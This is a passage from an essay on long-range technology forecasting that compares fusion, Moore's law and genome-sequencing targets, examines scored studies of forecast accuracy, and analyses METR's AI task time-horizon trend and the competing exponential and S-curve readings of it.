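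Post also explained why a researcher could stay optimistic. The time plasma takes to leak out grows with the square of a machine's size, so a bigger machine can make up for poor confinement. If plasma leaks ten times faster than hoped, the machine has to be about 3.2 times larger in every direction, which makes its volume about 32 times larger and raises its cost. The two explanations are hard to separate because the difficult physics required expensive machines, which governments then declined to fund.

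Some fusion projects did get their funding and still missed their targets. Europe, Japan and the United States built large tokamaks in the 1980s to reach breakeven or its equivalent, and none managed it in that decade. Japan's machine could not enter an improved mode of confinement that German researchers had discovered by accident in 1982, and engineers had to rebuild it. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which compresses fuel with lasers, is a stronger test of whether funding is enough, because the US government paid for it mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them, and annual spending on laser fusion nearly tripled between 1995 and 1999. NIF still opened in 2009, seven years late and at almost twice the planned cost, and took 13 more years to ignite its fuel.

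Lack of money is a good explanation for why the United States built no successor to TFTR, but a fully funded programme might still not have had a reactor in 1998. Most of the machines that governments did fund took longer or achieved less than their designers had promised, and Logic III left little room for delays or shortfalls.

### Ignition, ITER and the companies

NIF met one definition of ignition in August 2021, when the reaction began to spread through the fuel, and another on 5 December 2022, when it passed breakeven with a gain of 1.5. A forecast of "ignition" could therefore count as correct in either year. Wurzel and Hsu report that the gain rose to about 2.4 by 2024 and 4.13 in April 2025, by which time eight shots had passed breakeven. The triple product doesn't track this progress, because a better burn blows the fuel apart sooner and shortens the confinement time. The best shots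 therefore have lower triple products than earlier ones.

A gain of 4.13 is still far below what a power plant would need. Gain compares the energy released with only the laser energy that reaches the target, and NIF draws about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver about 2. The best shot therefore released around 3% of the energy the facility consumed. Newer lasers are much more efficient, but a plant would still need a gain of around 100 on each shot, with many shots a minute.

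Between 1997 and 2024, the expected completion date of ITER, the international tokamak meant to reach a gain of 10, moved back 27 years, so completion was 11 years away in both years. In 1997 its planners expected to finish in 2008. They later switched to a smaller and cheaper design, to be ready in 2016, and by 2018 the date was 2025. In July 2024, IFP gave the date as 2035. ITER now schedules deuterium-tritium operation for 2039.

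Private companies are more hopeful. IFP counted 43 of them in 2023, with $6.2 billion in total funding. The best funded is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, whose stronger magnets should allow a much smaller tokamak. Its test machine, SPARC, is projected to start in 2027, two years later than first planned, and to reach a triple product about eight times TFTR's record. Another company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.

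The highest triple product from a private company's machine in Wurzel and Hsu's tables is 6.3 × 10¹⁸, from Tokamak Energy's ST40 in 2022, which is 1/125 of TFTR's record. A jump is still possible, because SPARC relies on well-tested tokamak physics and a magnet its developer has already demonstrated. The forecast for SPARC is the most useful of these to watch, because within a few years the machine will either reach a stated level of performance or miss it.

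### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law began as a forecast and eventually became a target for companies. Moore later doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 version. That changed when memory chips became a standard product that many firms could make and that sold mainly on price.

The contest over the 64-kilobit memory chip, around 1980, shows how competition kept firms to the schedule. Most American firms introduced new techniques early, to save time on the next generation of chips, and ran into delays. Such delays would once have held back the whole industry, but Japanese firms, helped by a partly government-funded research programme, improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years sooner. The first firms to sell a new chip could raise production and cut prices before competitors arrived, so a late chip could do a firm serious harm,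 even when the delay came from trying to advance too quickly.

From the early 1990s the American chip industry, and later an international group, published its schedule as a roadmap listing what each future generation of chips would need from lenses, resists, materials and testing equipment. Requirements with no known solution were marked in red. A lens maker could then start work years ahead, trusting that the resist would be ready at the same time. The roadmap did better at coordinating suppliers than at forecasting. Its clock speed forecasts were badly wrong in both directions, as the record of heat limits showed. It also underestimated how fast line widths would shrink, and a public schedule gave each company a reason to beat it. The 1994 edition expected lines of 0.18 microns in 2001 and 0.13 microns in 2004, but leading manufacturers had them in 1999 and 2001.

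The target survived partly because people kept changing it. Moore gave a doubling time of one year in 1965 and two years in 1975. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, memory chips doubled in density about every 26 months, while the press usually wrote 18. The quantity being measured also changed, from the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, to the density of memory chips, and then to the transistor count or even the speed of processors. Moore's 1975 chart had no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he could not find any products from those years that were close to the limit of what was possible.

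These differences grow large over time. In 20 years, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about 10,000-fold, while one that doubles every 26 months grows about 600-fold. Anyone who cites Moore's law as a forecast that held for half a century has to say which version they mean, because otherwise the law can be made to fit whatever the industry did. Its success is also poor evidence for extrapolation in general, because chipmakers treated it as a target and spent heavily to meet it.

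### The thousand-dollar genome

In December 2001, when the official cost of a human genome was about $95 million, scientists at an NHGRI meeting began to talk about sequencing one for $1,000. If the price had kept falling at the pace of the next six years, it would have reached $1,000 only in 2028. The goal therefore required a break in the trend, and nobody could have derived it by extrapolating from past costs.

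In 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) began awarding grants to cut the cost of sequencing a genome to $100,000 by about 2009 and $1,000 by about 2014. Its official cost figure fell below $100,000 between October 2008 and January 2010. In January 2014 Illumina announced a machine that it said could sequence a genome for $1,000, but buyers had to spend $10 million on the equipment, and the price left out overheads such as electricity. NHGRI's fuller accounting fell below $1,000 only around 2019. The $1,000 target was therefore met on time by Illumina's accounting and about five years late by NHGRI's, and even the later date is far ahead of the old trend.

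It is less clear how much the target itself achieved. Executives from two of the companies behind the new machines, 454 Life Sciences and Solexa, spoke at a conference on the $1,000 genome in October 2002, two years before the grants. The goal may have caught on because people in the field already expected such machines. A $10 million prize for sequencing 100 genomes at that price had no effect. Its organizers cancelled it in 2013, before the competition took place, saying innovation had outpaced it.

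### Why the fusion plan failed where these succeeded

The biggest difference is that the other two technologies were useful long before they reached their targets. A laboratory could do good science with a $100,000 genome, and a chip with half the planned number of transistors still sold. Each step helped pay for the next. A fusion machine below its threshold produces nothing to sell, so ERDA's plan depended on Congress approving money every year for two decades, for a product that would arrive after most of the members had left office. When oil became cheap, nothing else sustained the funding.

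Chipmaking and DNA sequencing could also advance despite individual failures. Several firms tried different ways of reading DNA at once, and most of them lost without delaying the winner. Memory makers brought out a new generation about every three years. Logic III, by contrast, allowed six or seven years for each of its main machines, and each design depended on the previous machine's results, so a single disappointment could delay the programme by a decade.

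Moore and the fusion planners of 1976 also differed in how much they knew about the next step. Moore's 1965 forecast needed no finer printing than manufacturers already had. The fusion planners were extending rules of thumb about how confinement grew with machine size, and nobody really knew why tokamaks worked as well as they did. Even with full funding, their plan would have carried the risk that those rules would fail in larger machines.

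NIF had the same kind of physics problem and missed its dates by years, but it reached ignition. The government kept funding it through a decade of disappointing shots because weapons scientists could use the experiments whether or not the fuel ignited. The private fusion companies have no customer for experiments that fall short, and their dates depend on how long investors will wait.

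## What large collections of scored forecasts show

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser found that most arguments about whether forecasts ten or more years ahead work cite either a few that came true or famous failures. Such examples can make forecasting look easy or hopeless, depending on which are chosen. A fairer test is to extract as many forecasts as possible from a set of old documents and score them all. The few researchers who have done this mostly found that forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion, but their evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests.

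### Sixteen reports and 423 forecasts

Muehlhauser's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned one of these studies. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, among them *The Limits to Growth*, United Nations population projections and two NASA surveys of space technology. All looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team judged 761 specific enough to score and determined the outcomes of 435. It then dropped 12 with extreme timing errors, leaving 423.

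A forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, and the margin on each side was 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003, while one predicted in 1970 for 2000 could happen at any time from 1991 to 2009. The table leaves out two methods that had fewer than ten forecasts each:

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Happened at any date | Average timing error |
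|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in numbers | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5 years |
| Trends described in words | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7 years |
| Computer models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5 years |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% | 7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10 years |

The gap between numerical trends and expert opinion is far too large to be chance if each forecast counts as separate evidence. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts with known outcomes came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, and all the trends described in words came from one NASA report. Half of the successful forecasts from numerical trends came from another NASA report, in which 19 of 28 forecasts were right. In the other two main sources of numerical trends, 19 of 50 forecasts (38%) were right, which is no better than the rate for forecasts from models.

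The table therefore compares a handful of documents as much as it compares methods, and the documents covered different subjects. RAND's experts considered topics such as general immunization and intelligent machines, whereas the largest set of numerical trends covered urban and rural population growth. Population is relatively easy to forecast because it changes slowly and most of the people who will be adults in 20 years have already been born.

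The data do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. Mullins tested whether each method did significantly worse than a guess, and treated any method that did not as having done better. The experts succeeded 17% of the time, which was worse than the guess, but not significantly. When the 12 dropped forecasts, all of them failures, are included, the experts' rate falls to 15%, which is significantly worse than guessing.

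A third conclusion was that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late. This covers only the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened, since nobody can calculate a timing error for the rest. Some of the other 187 predicted that things would stay as they were, but many were probably too optimistic. Every date that researchers have given for fusion electricity would also be left out of the average, because it has not yet been achieved.

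### Whether and when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, tested nine attributes of technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. However, expert forecasts produced the highest number of events that eventually happened. They concluded that expert forecasts are best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

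Both results can be true because they use different standards. Suppose experts predict 100 inventions, and 80 eventually appear, but only 30 near the predicted date. A trend line gives dates for 100 other events, and 60 happen, including 45 near the predicted date. The experts are better at predicting what will happen but worse at predicting when. A specialist may know that a device is feasible without knowing who will pay for it or how long the engineering will take. Wilbur Wright's forecasts about flight fit this pattern. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a scored sample, suggests that futurists also tended to judge feasibility well but were too optimistic about dates.

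Scoring a prediction as correct no matter when the event happens also favours forecasters who predict inventions, because a prediction that something will exist can become correct later but can't become wrong again.

The 2018 study did not replicate the finding about experts. Only a third of the events that experts predicted had happened at all, compared with two thirds of those predicted from numerical trends. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one report, so this is weak evidence against experts in general, but their advantage in predicting whether an event will happen remains unconfirmed.

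The same group had enlarged its first study in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first study covered 310 verified forecasts and the enlarged one covered 1,055, from 300 documents. Numerical trends again did best, and short-term forecasts again did better than longer-term ones. In both 2012 and 2018, Mullins was unable to build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes. Method and horizon therefore help in estimating how accurate forecasts are on average, but help little in judging any particular forecast.

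Meng, Way and colleagues compared the two methods on the same questions in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They took ranges that experts had given for the future costs of six energy technologies, produced other ranges by extending past costs with Moore's law and Wright's law, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer on the whole, and their ranges contained the actual cost more often. Both methods predicted too little progress for almost every technology. The sample is small, and all six technologies were in a sector that governments subsidized heavily. But because both methods forecast the same costs, a difference in subject matter cannot explain why the models did better.

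### Why distance seemed not to matter

The 2018 study found almost the same success rate at every horizon, whereas Fye and colleagues had found that longer-range forecasts were less accurate. One reason for the difference is that the 2018 study included no forecasts shorter than ten years, so it could not have detected a drop in accuracy over the first decade.

The other reason is the 30% rule, which allows three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine years for a thirty-year one. Mullins's random guesser assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the permitted window is 0.6*t* years plus the predicted year itself, so

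chance of a lucky success = (1 + 0.6*t*) / 59

This is 12% at ten years and 32% at thirty. The table compares the study's success rates with the average chance of luck in each group, assuming that forecasts were spread evenly within it:

| Years ahead | Succeeded | Would succeed by luck | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 12% | 2.9 |
| 11–20 | 34% | 17% | 1.9 |
| More than 20 | 37% | 31% | 1.2 |

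Forecasts made further ahead were less accurate relative to chance, and those made more than 20 years ahead were only slightly better than guesses. Farmer and Lafond measured errors in forecast costs directly and also found that they grew with the forecast horizon.

The estimates of how often forecasts would succeed by luck are rough. Muehlhauser did not find either study's model of random guessing convincing, and a city's population is not equally likely to pass a given level in any of 59 years. Mullins's 21% is also too low even if its assumptions are accepted, because it averages over forecasts from 1 to 36 years ahead, and the shortest horizon in the study was ten years. Starting the average at ten years raises it to 25%.

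### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate how each forecast had turned out.

The judges rated the forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades, and about 45 of the 100 were. Albright then sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were right, but in each of the other fields, fewer than half were.

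Albright attributed the difference to sustained trends already visible in 1967. Moore had published his extrapolation of chip complexity two years earlier, and anyone who believed it could expect cheap computing to spread. Human hibernation, the subject of two of the four worst-rated forecasts, had no similar record of progress. This agrees with the results on numerical trends, although Kahn and Wiener were not extrapolating numerical data.

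The computing forecasts may also have been easier. One of the four best-rated entries was "Pervasive business use of computers", and large companies were already buying computers in 1967. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts at the time, so we cannot tell how many of the 100 would have seemed obvious. The judges disagreed most about loosely worded entries, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

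Kahn and Wiener were far too confident on almost any reading. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, which could mean that they expected that many to come true. Muehlhauser supports this reading by citing the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener put the odds of these within a factor of five of even, or at most 5 to 1 (83%). If they thought everything on the main list was more likely than that, they gave each entry a probability above 83%.

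The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts with probabilities, shows how costly this was. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it and averages the results, so lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation a 90% chance and 45 of the 100 came true, their score was

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

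A forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The list contained real information about which fields would advance, but a planner who relied on its stated confidence would have done worse than that forecaster.

### How the scoring rule changes the record

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of a set of 147 of his predictions were accurate. He counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out. Without those 12, the figure is 78%. The blogger Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which one article had cited in support of the 86%, and judged only 7% accurate. The two figures may not cover exactly the same predictions, but the gap is so wide that it must come mainly from how generously they were judged.

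Forecasters who grade themselves tend to report high scores. The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight scored his and his colleagues' predictions at about 67%. Luu graded other people's predictions and gave the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kaku's score would have doubled if Luu had given full credit for one half-right prediction. Luu also gave 100% to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. A perfect score is much easier for someone who chooses safe questions, so these percentages are not a ranking of forecasters' skill.

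Accuracy scores also depend on whether partly correct forecasts get credit. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Experts rated the accuracy of each forecast, and the average was 0.76. If half the forecasts in a set were fully right and the other half were half right, the set would average 0.75, but it would score 50% without partial credit.

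Mullins's rule could be harsh as well as generous, because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. Notes that Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's essay include several odd results. A 1978 report predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the forecast was scored as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early for the 30% rule. A 1975 forecast about which antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985 failed because the stations already had them in 1972. The rule was generous to many forecasts that something would *not* happen, giving them a timing error of zero, which makes little sense for an event without a date. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

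Vaguely worded forecasts are hard to score. RAND's experts predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they did not define "reliable". Mullins fixed the meanings of such words in advance. "Several" meant four to ten, "significant" meant more than 15%, and a statement that something "may" happen did not count as a forecast. This makes the scoring consistent, but the original forecasters might have objected to the scorer's definitions.

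Forecasts without verified outcomes are a larger gap. Mullins's team could not verify 326 of the 761 assessable forecasts, because it ran out of time or could not find good enough evidence. Of the 435 with verified outcomes, 152 succeeded, or 35%. The rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unverified forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. The true rate is unlikely to be near either extreme, but 35% may be too high, because forecasts about things that governments measure are easier to check and may also be easier to get right.

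The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. In the study he published in 2005, experts assigned probabilities to answers that covered every possibility without overlapping, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. Random guessing on that question succeeds one time in three, so the baseline is clear. But his questions were about politics and economics, and few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their end dates when he published. Most forecasts in his later tournaments looked only one to six months ahead. Nobody has yet run a study of this quality on technologies over several decades, partly because of how long it would take.

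### What carries over to an unknown ceiling

None of these collections records whether a technology's ceiling was known at the time of the forecast. Only 128 of Mullins's 435 forecasts were about technology, and these ranged from sensors to air transport. The success rates also average together trends that continued and trends that stopped, so they can't show which method works best when the ceiling is unknown.

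Kahn and Wiener's 1967 computing forecasts did well because computing kept improving for the rest of the century. Three years later, in *Future Shock*, Alvin Toffler listed the speed of travel among the trends he expected to transform society, citing 400 mph in 1938, 800 mph in 1958 and 4,000 mph soon afterwards. Luu says Toffler tended to name trends just before they stopped. Computing power and travel speed had both looked exponential, and nothing in either record showed that buyers would soon stop paying for faster travel.

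Where a numerical record exists, the evidence still favors starting from a trend over starting from an expert's date. Meng and colleagues provide the best evidence because they tested both methods on the same questions, though their study is the smallest. Their study supports extending the measured rate but not assuming that progress will accelerate. Kurzweil assumed acceleration for human lifespans. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and within a decade would be rising by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, it was rising by 0.3 years every year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

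Experts may still be the better guide to whether a technology can work at all, especially when it is below its threshold and has no sales or price data to extrapolate. The evidence is a single result that a later study failed to replicate, so it gives forecasters a reason to consult experts on feasibility but not to trust their dates.

The collections also give a rough starting probability for a dated prediction. About 37% of Mullins's technology forecasts came true within the 30% window. This suggests that a machine predicted to exist in 20 years has a little over a one in three chance of arriving between 14 and 26 years from now. A forecaster with detailed knowledge might reasonably go higher or lower, but would need much stronger support than Kahn and Wiener had to justify a probability of 90%.

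## The AI time-horizon trend and the dispute over its shape

The most widely used numerical record of AI progress tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It goes back only to 2019, and in that time the length has grown from seconds to many hours. Some researchers have concluded from much the same data that growth was about to slow, others that it would continue at a steady rate, and others that it was speeding up towards a date when the trend line would become vertical.

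### Why percentage scores flatten

AI developers usually report progress as percentage scores on benchmarks, which level off near 100% however fast the models improve. Suppose a model starts at 10%, and the odds of a correct answer double with every new version. Its scores are then 10%, 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78%, 88%, 93% and 97%. Calculated from the unrounded scores, the largest gain is about 17 points and the last is about 3, although the odds doubled every time. Progress that really was slowing could produce similar scores.

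Plotting the logarithm of the odds, as Fisher and Pry did with market shares, would turn these scores into a straight line. But near the top, the odds depend on only a few questions. On a benchmark of 400 questions, a score of 99% means four wrong answers, and getting two of those four right roughly doubles the odds. If the answer key is wrong on those four questions, the score can't show any further progress. Developers then switch to a harder benchmark, where scores start low again, and the two sets of scores have no common scale.

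### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed measuring AI systems by their time horizon, a scale with no built-in upper limit. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes to do the task.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. AI systems then attempt each task several times, and METR scores each attempt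 as a pass or a fail, regardless of how long the AI takes.

For each AI, METR fits a curve to the passes and fails:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic function again, but it now describes one AI's results on tasks of different lengths rather than growth over time.

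OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These imply a *β* of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 27% on an eight-hour task. These are averages over many tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

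The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. METR's March 2025 line showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months. The best model then was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The formula sets no upper limit on *h*, so as long as there are enough long tasks to measure it, a slowdown in the trend would reflect slower improvement in AI rather than a limit of the scale.

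### The pace since 2025

Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Estimates published since then are mostly around four months for models released since 2024. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

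The table shows some of the 50% time horizons. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the rows are not perfectly comparable:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
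| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

At the start of 2026, a forecaster had to choose between the long-run pace and the recent one, as a forecaster of sequencing costs did in 2012. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, the long-run doubling time of seven months gives 18 hours by the end of 2026, and the recent doubling time of four months gives 48. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance of a figure below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

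In DNA sequencing, the older, slower rate gave the better forecast after the break in the trend. Opus 4.6 was above both trend lines, since even the four-month doubling time would have given a time horizon of less than 8 hours by February. But a single model is weak evidence about a slope, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain.

### When the long tasks run out

A time horizon has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, none longer than 30 hours. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured how long humans took on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

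Cotra counted 19 software-engineering tasks in the set that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If an AI passed every task, the formula would give no finite time horizon, because a longer one would always fit the results slightly better. A time horizon becomes uncertain when the tasks run out, whereas a percentage score stops at 100%. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

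The shortage of tasks had already begun to matter by December 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post by shash42 that month, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then determined a leading model's time horizon, so one or two more successes raised it significantly. Running each task many times only partly helps, because an AI tends either to pass a given task every time or to fail it every time. Eight attempts at each of 14 tasks therefore give much less information than 112 independent results.

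With so few long tasks, the estimate for a leading model depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by sloping more gently, which moves the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks. Removing the easy failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

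The same note also reports time horizons calculated without the tasks whose text is public, since a developer might have trained on them. Most models' 50% time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to just over 7 hours. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks that the model had done very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

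Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR estimated that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's own estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be somewhat shorter than they look, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. METR's rough correction for this lowers the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

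Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a consistent error. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the trend would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

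In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, some of which it described as more open-ended. The full title of its post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

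### What a tenfold rise means

METR's formula assumes that making a task ten times longer makes it harder for an AI by the same amount, whatever the task's original length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced ln *t*, where *t* is the time a human takes, with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI, and fitted its shape to the data.

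The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is therefore barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. An AI that has just mastered 3-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to reach a 30-minute time horizon, but much more to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's chart both steps are a factor of ten and look the same height. The fusion triple product had a similar flaw, because some ways of raising it brought a reactor much closer to its goal than others did.

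Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results on held-out tasks better than the type of curve METR uses. The improvement was mostly for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The estimates for the strongest AIs barely changed, so the finding affects the middle of the chart more than its recent end. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth.

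They also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it back into human time. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's straight-line formula may therefore track ability better than it tracks the length of task an AI can do. The distinction hardly matters while the two rise together, but nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in step with human time on tasks longer than 30 hours. Time horizons could leap with only a small gain in ability if the conversion curve is flat again somewhere beyond that point, or stall while AI keeps improving at its old pace if the curve is steep.

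### An inflection point on 6 June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the data supported a slowdown about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. METR had also tried an S-curve in its original study, but had put the inflection point far in the future.

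Much of this disagreement probably comes from the way Ge and colleagues measured error. They chose the curve with the smallest squared error in the time horizon itself, whereas METR's trend line has the smallest squared error in its logarithm. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4, and overstates GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20%:

| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
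|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, wrong by a factor of 2 | 16 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5, wrong by 20% | 751 | 0.03 |

If errors are measured in minutes, the small relative error on GPT-5 counts 47 times as much as the large one on GPT-4, whereas in logarithms the GPT-4 error counts 14 times as much as the GPT-5 error. The models released before 2024 all had short time horizons, so they have almost no effect on a fit in minutes, which closely follows the last few points. Those points rose by roughly the same number of minutes each month from late 2024 to late 2025, as in the middle of an S-curve.

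Measuring error in minutes can be justified if the question is how much work AI can do, since an error of an hour matters more than an error of four minutes. But it leaves very little data for estimating a ceiling. Ge and colleagues reported a much smaller squared error for their S-curve than for METR's exponential, though they noted that the two are not directly comparable. The comparison was very unlikely to favour the exponential, because an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best S-curve can never fit the same points worse.

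A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the inflection point implies a ceiling. METR measured 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve with its inflection point between those two values in early June levels off between 3 and 3.7 hours. Models had already passed this ceiling when the paper appeared on 9 February 2026. METR had published results of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 in December and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 on 4 February. On 20 February it added Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The bottom of that model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is still well above the implied ceiling, as is METR's 7-hour estimate excluding the public tasks.

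S-curves fitted early in Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemics also put the inflection point too soon. The time-horizon data have few points, and new models arrive in bursts, so half a year with few releases can easily look like the start of a plateau. METR says it does not use S-curves because ceilings fitted to early data are unreliable.

Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. It would therefore be unfair to score 6 June 2025 as a failed forecast. However, the later results show that the S-curve's good fit was not evidence of a nearby ceiling.

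### Stacked S-curves

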